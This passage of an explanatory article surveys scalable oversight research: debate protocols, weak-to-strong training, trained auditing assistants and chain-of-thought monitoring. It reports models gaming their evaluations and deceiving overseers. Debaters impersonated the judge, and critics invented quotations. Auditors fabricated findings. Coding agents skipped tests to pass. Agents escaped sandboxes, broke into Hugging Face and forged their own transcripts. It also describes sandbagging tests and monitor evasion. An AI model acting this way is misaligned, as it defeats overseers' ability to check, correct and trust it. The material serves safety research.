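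They also point out that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standard and have to learn it one verdict at a time. They construct cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

Errors by the judge can also cause the learner to make many more mistakes. Suppose the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, and the judge gets k debates wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes. In the worst cases that Lechner and colleagues construct for debate, the mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × k. If d is 5, a hundred bad verdicts could cause mistakes on the order of 500. These cases were built for a proof and don't predict how a language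 model will behave, but they show that a mostly reliable judge may not be good enough.

The objection seems right about PSPACE, which was always a distant ideal. It is weaker against the refund example, where the debaters need no superhuman computation or secret knowledge, and the judge just lacks the time to add 1,024 numbers. When a debater knows something the judge doesn't, whether debate works depends largely on whether the debater can point to evidence the judge can examine.

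### Early experiments

In the first test of debate, a toy experiment, Irving and colleagues had a classifier identify handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to influence its answer. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Tests with non-expert human supervisors followed in 2022. The sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues let people question a chatbot but had no opposing debater. Other researchers staged debates between people about questions on long texts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that one or two turns of argument did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A 2023 study got better results with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4.

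*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested weaker judges of stronger models by giving the debaters a science-fiction story that the judges could not read. In debate, two models argued for different answers to a question about the story. In "consultancy", the usual comparison, a single model argued for one answer while the judge questioned it. The results for debate were positive, and human judges did better than AI judges under every procedure. A Google DeepMind study from the same year had more mixed results when the debaters had no text hidden from the judges. Debate may therefore help more when judges lack information than when they lack skill. That would partly answer Lechner and colleagues, but a model can cite a story as evidence much more easily than it can cite something it learned from a trillion words of training.

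In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went on to train the debaters. AI judges answered more reading questions correctly when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a lone consultant to persuade did not improve the judges' accuracy. The choice of judge affects these comparisons. A speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* described an earlier experiment in which the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look especially bad. Arnesen's team used a better-calibrated judge, and debate still did better than consultancy.

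### Training against a weaker judge

These experiments mostly measured whether debate helps the judge. For a developer, it matters more whether a model trained on the judge's verdicts gets better at the task. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon passed it.

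In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward, r, was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the vote and earned 1 − r. In both versions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. A third run rewarded correct answers directly, which showed roughly what a perfect judge could achieve.

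Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly and then stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline reached 72.6% and training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between them. The gain of about two percentage points is small. The stability is more useful, because on a task with no answer key a developer can't see accuracy falling and doesn't know when to stop training. Two other attempts to protect the judge, letting it compare two solutions and making the model write its solution in numbered steps, did worse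 than the baseline.

The critic wasn't very honest either. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers capped its critiques at 150 words. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capitals. Letting the proposer answer the critic then raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with a single critique. The researchers think that training with debate will probably lead the players to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them.

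*RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells et al., 2026) reports something similar with smaller open models. In one run, a critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy still improved, but the published results come from a single random seed.

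Training can still favour good solutions when a critic lowers every score. If the critic halves the judge's scores, a good solution might fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and a bad one from 0.4 to 0.2, so the good one still earns more. In a blog post with the same title as the DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first answer once training ends. They want the critic to behave like a highly motivated defence attorney, and they don't mind if it lies.

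That makes sense for training, but a company deciding whether to merge the refund code needs the verdict itself, and a judge that rejects most correct work would be nearly useless to it.

### Does the critic have to be an opponent?

A critic can help without being adversarial. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) separates the effect of having a critic from the effect of making it adversarial. For each of 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, a model generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, at a cost of about $500 per problem. A weaker model then scored the exchanges. The researchers selected each side's most successful attempts instead of retraining the debaters.

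Selecting whatever the judge liked best sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique generally improved accuracy. Selecting the harshest critiques made almost no further difference, though the samples were too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

In a follow-up comment, Jacob Pfau, an outside mentor on the project, compared two ways to use extra critiques. One averages the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, and the other searches for the critique most damaging to a solution. Averaging had a large effect, while the adversarial search had a minimal effect except on programming problems where the proposer could also reply. Pfau was surprised that this debate-like pooling beat a majority vote by about 20 percentage points, because recent work had found that elaborate ways of pooling answers do no better than a majority vote.

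An invented example shows how averaging a judge's scores could work better than using the lowest one. Suppose the judge scores a correct solution at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 after four different critiques, and a wrong one at 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Averaging would select the correct solution, by 0.7 to 0.375. Using the lowest score would select the wrong one, by 0.3 to 0.2, because a single misleading critique fooled the judge about the correct solution.

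One of the published transcripts shows how easily that can happen. The problem was to find the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point on a branching path. In a small case, with three points in a row and the walker starting in the middle, the proposer's formula gave 6. The critic claimed the answer was 4. The judge, which could reply with only one word, put the chance that the solution was correct at zero, compared with 59% after a milder critique. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach an end and then an average of four more to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the formula, but it had accepted a false calculation as the proof.

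By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Both findings could be true, because Arcadia's researchers only chose among a few dozen existing answers, while long training gives a model time to find whatever a fixed critic overlooks. It would be premature to drop the adversary based on 28 problems.

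The judge also needs some ability of its own. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues (2026) let the critic decide whether to agree with a solution. Debate failed with some pairs of models because the judge summarised the arguments instead of verifying them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when it tried to verify them. The judge was also the bottleneck when Kenton and colleagues trained critics on known answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Some people also support training models specifically to examine other models, instead of having the same model play both parts.

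### Learning from weak labels

Weak-to-strong training, the method that Anthropic's nine Claude agents worked on, does not change the supervisor's judgement. It can work if the strong model already learned the relevant skill in pretraining, because the weak supervisor's labels then only need to show it which skill to use.

If 150 of 1,000 refunds are labelled wrongly and the errors are scattered at random, the rule that best fits the labels is probably still the correct one. If all 150 errors are on refunds in foreign currencies, a rule that gets those refunds wrong fits the labels better, and the strong model may learn it. The method therefore copes best with random errors, which extra raters could also fix.

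Anthropic failed to get a clear gain on a production model, which is another reason for caution. Developers can combine weak-to-strong training with the other methods, for example by using debate to produce better labels.

### Flawed judges and hidden flaws

All these methods rely on a supervisor that makes mistakes, and models tend to learn to exploit those mistakes during training. Geoffrey Irving, now Resolution's chief scientist, compared this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours to training a Go program only to beat one opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that work on that opponent and then loses badly to a strong player. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that the same will happen with any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. They propose debate as a possible solution because the critic improves along with the model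 it attacks. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the design, while AI judges decided individual cases.

That reply has some experimental support in mathematics, where every problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find persuasive nonsense much harder to recognise when a problem has no definite answer.

Some arguments are also hard to split up. Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several ways to cheat, then got stuck on one. A debater could make a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that something was probably wrong somewhere, and the other could demand to know where.

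In the refund example, this would mean that B is sure A's total is wrong but can't work out any of the running totals. If B guessed which half contained the error at each of ten halvings, B would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at the right refund. Almost every time, the judge would check a correct addition and rule for A.

Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Irving expects they could also affect amplification and other methods once models exceed what people can reliably supervise, and says there is no good solution yet. Prover-estimator debate is an attempt at a solution, and Overman and Bayati cite it for analysing the conditions under which such debates stay reliable. Those conditions help only if real problems meet them and training reaches the strategies the theory recommends. Resolution's founders themselves say debate would be useless if its safe outcomes existed in theory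 but practical training couldn't reach them.

Other judgements are spread throughout a task, so an auditor can't check them separately. Pfau gives the example of a model writing a new codebase, which involves dozens of small choices about structure, what to plot and which patterns deserve attention.

### Is it mostly a matter of cost?

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that the more central case is an AI system taking more actions than people have time to review. Shlegeris thinks people focus too much on actions no human could understand. On this view, much of the danger comes from early transformative models that aren't vastly smarter than people. A company could probably understand any one of their actions if it spent its whole budget on it, but it has to spread that budget over all of them.

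Debate would be worth having even if it never revealed anything that a patient expert would have missed, because it could save expert time. A company that receives fifty code changes a day, five days a week, would need 250 reviewers if each change took an expert a week to review. If debate pointed reviewers to the doubtful parts and cut each review to an hour, six or seven people could do the work.

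Shlegeris also distinguishes how many judgements a company can afford from how long they take to arrive. An agent that has to wait two days for approval of a risky action is much less useful, and training works less well when feedback is delayed. If larger models learn more from each example, developers might do better with a few very careful judgements than with many quick ones.

This is a convincing account of much of the work that AI does today, including most code, and it makes the problem look more manageable. But obfuscated arguments remain an obstacle. A commenter replying to Shlegeris agreed with the emphasis on quantity but said that more reviewing time may not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes's honest debaters had trouble because they didn't know where the flaw was, not because they lacked reviewers.

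### Use by AI companies

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that no frontier AI laboratory had been documented using such scalable oversight protocols in production, though they credited the field with progress in limited scenarios. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so undocumented use is possible.

Irving says the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of scalable oversight. Irving has no inside knowledge of recent training, but believes the companies have been training reasoning models on other models' critiques of their work. This method can extend training to tasks without automatic checks, but Irving expects it to break down eventually. In the DeepMind experiments, training against a lone AI judge broke down every time.

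No one has yet shown that debate can do better on the tasks companies would most want it for, such as open-ended research and writing maintainable code. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to try such tasks next. They suggest training small models with a small judge and using a more powerful model's answers as a stand-in for the correct ones, while keeping that model out of training.

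## The case for training separate models to examine AI systems

In debate, the same model often plays both the author and the critic. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the nonprofit lab Transluce, would instead have separate oversight assistants do the examining. *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) gives examples of what people should be able to ask these assistants. A company could ask whether its refund agent has an objective it wouldn't admit to, or whether the agent treats customers differently once it has guessed something about their identity.

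Steinhardt argues against relying on the best general chatbot to answer these questions, because it won't be superhuman at supervision until general AI is superhuman, and by then it will be too late. Models' skills are also uneven, so a model may be better at writing the refund code than at helping anyone check it. Steinhardt thinks narrow models can provide superhuman help with supervision sooner, because they only have to outperform people at examining AI.

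If this works, organisations that can't afford to build a frontier model could still do leading work on supervision, without the conflict of interest of a company that evaluates its own product. However, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees supplied 6%, all as unrestricted personal donations. The companies themselves supplied none.

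### Hard to find, easy to check

AI has advanced fastest in fields with plentiful training data, such as mathematics and programming. Steinhardt argues that examining AI can become such a field. Finding a request that would make a coding assistant slip malware into a customer's program may take a huge search, but confirming the malware is then fairly easy. Discovering which parts of a network cause a behaviour is also hard, but researchers can test a proposed cause by changing those parts and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

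A computer can score an oversight assistant's attempts automatically, so developers can train the assistant on far more attempts than human raters could judge. AI systems also provide plenty of training material. A single collection of agent transcripts can contain 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The open model Llama 3.1 70B has 2.3 million neurons, small units that each compute one number for every token.

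A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the refund code sometimes pays twice, and an assistant searches for such a case without success. If the assistant would find 90% of such faults, the chance that the code is faulty drops to about 2%. If it would find only 30% of them, the chance is still about 15%. A company might reasonably merge the code at 2% but probably not at 15%, so it needs to know how good its assistant is at finding faults as well as what it found.

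### Three questions about three kinds of evidence

Steinhardt sorts the work by what people want to know about a model and where they look for the answer.

| | Behaviour | Internal representations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Analyse the transcripts of an agent's work | Describe what makes a neuron fire | Find out what a data set contains |
| What could happen? | Search for prompts that trigger a behaviour | Search for inputs that produce a given internal state | Search for data that would teach a model a given behaviour |
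| Why did it happen? | Change part of a prompt and see what difference it makes | Trace a behaviour to parts of the network | Trace a behaviour to particular training examples |

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigates a drop in scores on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents carry out complex tasks through a computer's command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on the official leaderboard, and 11.4 points below it when Transluce repeated the test. Transluce used Docent, its tool for analysing transcripts, to compare one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks. In under an hour, the analysis showed that the newer model had run out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one. The test's instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks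 where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex was 7 points ahead, so its low score probably didn't come from weaker skill.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a plan Steinhardt wrote in July 2026, suggests searching for training data with side effects to anticipate what could happen. An assistant might look for examples where training a model on them makes it talk as if the year were before 1900, even though fewer than 1% of the examples do so. A developer would want to know about such data before training on it.

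For example, Transluce used descriptions of individual neurons to investigate why models ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.8. A researcher who suspects that a model is processing the numbers as dates can suppress the neurons that respond to dates and see whether the answer changes.

### Searching for unwanted behaviour

Transluce has already trained assistants for two of these tasks. One of them, which it calls an investigator, looks for prompts that trigger a behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes how it is trained with reinforcement learning. The investigator reads a description of a behaviour and writes a prompt for the target model. An AI judge scores how well the target's reply fits the description, and that score is the reward. In another version, the investigator has to make the target produce an exact piece of text, which can be checked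 without a judge. Both versions succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Rare behaviours made this training difficult. If the target gives a harmful reply once in a million attempts, the investigator almost never earns a reward and can't tell whether it is improving. Transluce's solution, as Schwettmann explained in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025), was to add a separate proposal model that writes replies showing the behaviour. The researchers then calculate how likely the target would have been to write those replies itself. They call the resulting score the propensity bound:

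score = average of [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + λ × J(y)]

Here x is the prompt and y is a reply from the proposal model. The target would write that reply with probability p, and the proposal model with probability q. J is the judge's verdict, and λ sets how much the verdict counts. If every proposed reply shows the behaviour, the average of the first two terms is at most the logarithm of the target's true chance of showing it.

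Suppose the proposal model always writes the same harmful reply, so that q is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If one prompt gives the target a one-in-a-million chance of writing that reply, the first two terms come to −13.8. If a better prompt raises the chance to one in ten thousand, they come to −9.2. A hundred ordinary trials would probably not produce the reply with either prompt, but the score is clearly higher for the second, and the investigator can learn from that difference.

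With methods like these, Transluce searched more than 40 million tokens of prompts and found models that encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions or responded angrily to users. In one case Schwettmann described, the investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed user, and a Qwen model advised the user to cut a letter into their skin as a reminder of being alive.

The search shows that a model can behave like this, but not how often real users will encounter the behavior. Schwettmann said that measuring that frequency takes real user data or realistic simulated users, and Transluce has been working on the simulations. A developer that looked only at the worst replies could easily fix a one-in-a-billion failure before a common one.

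### Describing neurons

Transluce's other trained assistant describes what makes a neuron fire, meaning what makes its value unusually high. A language model reads a description and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on various pieces of text. The description's score depends on how well these predictions match the neuron's actual firing. Transluce trained the assistant on the highest-scoring descriptions.

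Suppose a neuron fires at 0.9 on "refund in euros", 0.8 on "price in yen", and zero on "refund in store credit" and "delivery date". Given the description "refunds", the simulator would wrongly predict activity on "refund in store credit" and miss it on "price in yen". Given "foreign currencies", it would predict the pattern almost exactly, so that description would score much higher. Nobody has to know in advance what the neuron does to score a description. The finished assistant, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the much larger GPT-4 at writing these descriptions.

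Such descriptions are useful only if individual neurons do something that people can put into words. Many researchers have doubted this because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they have studied combinations of neurons instead. However, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture them. They have AI agents write the descriptions, then they test these in several ways, including predicting when a neuron will fire and writing new text to make it fire. One neuron responds mostly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes, so a description that mentions only Colorado would be right in nearly every case but incomplete.

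Both assistants are narrow. People already use some of Transluce's tools outside the lab, and Transluce says developers have used its systems in aligning frontier models such as Claude 4.

### Trained auditors elsewhere

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Rosu and Wang tested the claim that specialised training can make up for size. They reported training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models in long conversations. They gave the target models hidden instructions to behave in some unwanted way, and the auditor had to identify the behaviour.

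The first two rewards Rosu and Wang used to train an auditor failed. When the auditor was rewarded for findings that looked concerning, it learned to fabricate alarming ones. When it received a yes-or-no reward for identifying the planted behaviour, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and choose the better one. They also made half of the training targets harmless, because an auditor trained only on harmful targets tends to report problems in harmless ones.

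The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms. Its realism score improved from 4.6 to 14.0, just above Opus's 13.1. These results are good evidence for Steinhardt's view that a narrow model can match a stronger general one, though matching Opus 4.6 doesn't make an auditor superhuman.

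The examiner may not have to be a separate model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests an observer that shares the assistant's parameters but has a different role, answering questions about the assistant in the third person. Given one case where a behaviour occurred and one where it didn't, the observer assigned the higher probability to the right case about 91% of the time. An assistant trained to answer about itself in the first person did so 88% of the time. Accuracy rose with the amount of training data, and a mix of two kinds of data worked better than either alone. These results fit Steinhardt's emphasis on large and varied data, although the design is different.

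### The plan for a general assistant

Steinhardt's July 2026 plan is to replace the narrow assistants with a single assistant that can answer almost any question about a particular model. Transluce calls this assistant a foundation model for oversight. It would go through much the same training stages as a chatbot.

The data for the first stage would come from experiments written as computer programs. A program can alter a model's prompt, overwrite some of its internal numbers or give it extra training. It can then record the model's replies or internal numbers. During training, the assistant would see the program and some of its results, and predict the rest. Running the program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data.

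The assistant would also learn to work backwards. If a program prints its result before the input that led to it, the assistant has to infer what kind of input would produce that result. Steinhardt hypothesizes that people can write every well-defined question about a model in this form.

Transluce supports the hypothesis with worked examples. One tests whether a model's chain of thought determines its answer. The assistant would write alternative chains of thought that should lead to a different answer, and the program would insert them into the model. If the model still gave its original answer, its written reasoning would probably have little to do with how it reached that answer. The examples show that the format is flexible, but not that it covers every question.

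Steinhardt estimates that at least 10,000 papers exist on the science of machine learning, each describing about ten usable experiments. An AI model would turn these experiments into about 100,000 programs, and Transluce would run each program with about 10,000 different inputs. That would produce a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens, enough to train from scratch a model with tens of billions of parameters. A program that misrepresents its paper would still be usable, because the results come from running the program.

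Choosing the inputs is harder, as noted in the plan. The inputs determine the assistant's prior expectations, so a strange set would teach it to make poor inferences.

### A test for deliberate underperformance

The plan's main example asks when a model sandbags, which means that it deliberately performs worse than it could. The program works as follows:

1. It takes a description of a kind of task and asks Claude Opus 4.8 to write 20 tasks that fit.
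2. It gives each task to the model twice, once as written and once under a label marking it as a safety evaluation.
3. A judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program subtracts the average rating with the label from the average without it, and prints whether the gap is above 1.5.
5. It prints the description of the tasks.

Here are some invented scores for four security tasks:

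| Task | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in a refund form | 8 | 5 |
| Write a test for double payments | 9 | 7 |
| Review a password check | 7 | 6 |
| Replace an unsafe library | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The gap is 2.0, so the program prints "true" and then the description, "security work on payment software".

After training on many such records, the assistant can start from "true" and suggest descriptions. Suppose 90% of the descriptions in its training data concern ordinary programming and 10% concern security, and the gap exceeds 1.5 for 1% of the ordinary ones and 30% of the security ones. Given a large gap, the assistant should put the chance that the tasks concern security at:

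(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 77%

A person can then run the program on the suggested description and see whether the gap appears, without having to trust the assistant.

Some of these gaps would arise by chance. If the difference between the two ratings varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 1.3% of descriptions with no real effect will pass the threshold. An assistant that searches thousands of descriptions will find many of these false positives, so people should retest each positive result on new tasks.

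Even a gap that survives repetition wouldn't prove that the model was holding back on purpose. The label might make it more cautious, and the judge might mistake caution for lack of skill. The program also measures the effect of an obvious label, while a model might recognise a real evaluation from much subtler signs. Each record shows what the program returned, so in that sense Steinhardt is right that this kind of training data can never be "wrong", but the program may not measure what its author intended. The plan partly addresses this by having the assistant explain why its program fits the question and having people rate the explanations.

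### What remains to be built

Predicting results is unlikely to be enough for rare behaviours, so the plan adds reinforcement learning and lets the assistant revise its answer after feedback. Transluce gives an imagined example in which the assistant has to find prompts that make a model switch spontaneously from English into another language. The assistant first asks the model to answer half in Spanish, and the judge gives this 0.09 out of 1 because a switch on request isn't spontaneous. A prompt that quotes a Spanish proverb and asks what it means gets 0.44. A wider range of prompts, many about food or words that are hard to translate, gets 0.66. The scores are made up, but they illustrate that the reward should favour natural situations over forced ones.

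In the last stage, the assistant would learn to take a question in ordinary language and return a program, an explanation, suggested inputs and the resulting records.

Transluce intends to build up to this gradually, starting with single tasks, using about 10,000 records for each and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It would then train on about 100 tasks together and check whether training on many tasks improves performance on each. With about 10 million records and 100 billion parameters, the general assistant should beat the early specialised assistants at their own tasks without extra training. Steinhardt expects the success rate on the hardest tasks to stay at zero for some time, and would look for early progress in the propensity bound.

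By September 2026, Steinhardt had presented first results from this work, including assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters and scaling laws for eliciting behaviours (formulas for how performance improves with more training or larger models). Transluce's *Research* page also lists an August report on making models produce exact text and a November report on predicting the effects of extra training. These reports cover individual tasks, and the general assistant is still a plan.

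### When people can't verify the answer

Some failures are hard to verify even after someone finds them. A reward hack could be subtle enough to fool expert programmers. A model could also underperform at safety research, where nobody knows how good its work should have been. Steinhardt replies that such properties should break down into simpler ones that people can verify. An assistant that understood these simpler properties and how they fit together might understand reasoning that nobody could check directly.

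That may work for some questions, but it has the same weakness as iterated amplification when a flaw lies in how the parts combine. Steinhardt's automatic rewards are most convincing for failures that someone can recognise on sight, and the failures people worry about most in very capable models may not be so easy to recognise.

### Models that learn to fool the assistant

The approach also seems to assume that the examined model doesn't resist examination. A model that keeps getting more capable might learn to deceive the assistant, even if the assistant is better than any person at examining models. Steinhardt hopes that a sufficiently powerful assistant would catch this deception. The assistant itself could also be untrustworthy, but Steinhardt argues that it can be much smaller than a frontier model and is therefore less likely to develop strange properties. That argument looks weaker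 now that Transluce is training assistants with over a trillion parameters.

The evidence on uncooperative models is discouraging so far. According to Rosu and Wang, a test called AuditBench showed that AI developers' current auditing systems largely fail against models trained to resist them. Some of the skill of Rosu and Wang's own auditor transferred to AuditBench's models, so training an auditor helps, but nobody has shown that it helps enough.

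The problem could get worse if developers use an assistant's verdicts in training, because training would then reward better concealment. Developers could avoid this by using assistants only for audits, but that would make the assistants much less useful. As a compromise, developers could use an assistant to find flawed training tasks and then repair those tasks, so that the model never trains directly against the assistant.

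Steinhardt shares most of this concern and doubts that training on ratings should remain the main way to align models. If developers understood which training data leads to which behaviour, they could change the data instead of penalising the behaviour. Transluce's November report on the effects of extra training is a step towards this.

Some evidence suggests that direct use in training can work. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes an experiment in which a lie detector helped supervise models during training. Larger models were easier to keep honest, with undetected deception falling from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. But when the training data differed from the data used to build the detector, the detector could flag more honest replies than people could realistically review. This is a serious weakness because frontier developers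 constantly change their data.

### Relying on AI judges

Most of these methods also rely on one AI model to judge another. The neuron assistant, for instance, could learn to write descriptions that suit the simulator but mean little to people. Steinhardt thinks this probably happens to some extent. But the score still depends on how the neuron fires, which limits how inaccurate a description can be. Transluce also compared the descriptions with human ones and checked some by hand, and the higher-scoring descriptions seemed better.

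The elicitation assistants have less protection, since their reward can depend directly on a judge's opinion. In the plan's hypothetical run, a judge that is cheap to run scores the early attempts and a more expensive one scores the final answer. This should catch tricks that work only on the first judge, but not errors that both judges share. Steinhardt's ultimate test of an assistant is whether people who have used it can correctly answer questions about the examined model. That test doesn't require trusting an AI judge, but it is too slow to supply rewards for millions of training attempts.

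Investigators already rely on AI analysis that they can't fully check. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack involving a swarm of AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse this material, and in its report it called its own AI agents "often unreliable". Its staff could check a quotation against the original transcript, but they had no comparable way to check that the AI hadn't missed something important.

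## The case for keeping a frontier model readable

A model is easier to examine if it leaves a readable record of its work. Many researchers, including some at the frontier companies, want developers to treat readability as a design requirement for the models they already build. These researchers would first protect the chain of thought, because it is useful today, and also improve methods of reading the network's internals in case the chain of thought stops being informative.

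Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, attributes our ability to read current models' reasoning to luck. A decade earlier, researchers expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers, which would have left people able to supervise them only by watching what they did. Developers instead ended up with models that learn from human writing and reason in words.

### Why models write down their plans

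Almost every frontier model is a transformer, a network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and forward to later words, but it can't return from a higher layer to a lower one. To work further on a result from the top of the stack, the model has to output text and read it back in at the bottom.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation, and every step needs the result of the previous one. A calculation with 1,000 steps takes at least ten passes through the layers, so the model has to write down an intermediate result at least nine times. Real layers don't divide work so neatly, but they can also do only a limited number of successive steps in one pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore describes the chain of thought as the model's working memory for hard tasks.

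The limit forces a model to write something, but not necessarily something people can understand. Whether people can understand it depends on pretraining, which gives the model a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do.

Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't have to. Korbak reports that they often fail to keep a piece of information out of their reasoning when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found in March 2026 that frontier reasoning models had little control over their chains of thought. This tendency is a weaker basis for monitoring than the architectural limit, because further training could change it.

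The other part of the argument is that training on outcomes alone gives a model no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning, though stating that plan in its answer would lower its score.

Critics point to experiments in which a model's written reasoning left out something that had clearly influenced its answer. Korbak thinks people make too much of these results, because many of the tasks were easy enough to solve without writing anything. On difficult tasks, the written reasoning is often a much better guide. This is a good reply to worries about elaborate sabotage, but it doesn't help much with harm that takes little thought.

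### Monitoring a coding agent

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tested this in March 2025 while OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time. The model had to change code so that a set of tests passed. It found two cheats that worked in nearly every training task: quitting before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the software skip them. The researchers could find both cheats afterwards with simple text searches, so they could count how many instances a monitor had missed.

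They compared two monitors, both based on the older GPT-4o. One read only the agent's actions and final output, and the other also read its chain of thought.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Average for both | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, output and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

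The last column is approximate, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating and the searches covered only these two.

GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the model it monitored, so this is also a result about scalable supervision. In one case, the agent noticed that the tests checked only one function, judged a real solution "hard" and decided to "fudge" it by making the function always return true. Understanding that plan takes less skill than finding the same fault in the finished code. Even the smaller GPT-4o-mini caught some of the cheating.

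A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but was not running at the time. OpenAI was judging its own tool in hindsight, so this shouldn't count as a successful test, but it is still a good reason to run the monitors that already exist.

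### What monitoring can miss

Some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning. An agent with access to a customer database can delete it with one command. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* predicts that such cases will matter more as people trust AI with more high-stakes work. A model could also write out the harmless part of a difficult task and do the incriminating part inside the network.

More capable models may also learn to hide their intentions on purpose. Henry relays METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed. A developer that relies on written reasoning should at least store a copy where the agent can't change it.

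For these reasons, a stated plan to cheat is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, recommends chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers of defence.

### Penalising the model's stated intentions

When a monitor can recognise a plan to cheat, developers may be tempted to penalise the model for having it. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced agent. The agent could edit the tests, but they told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid the agent's edits.

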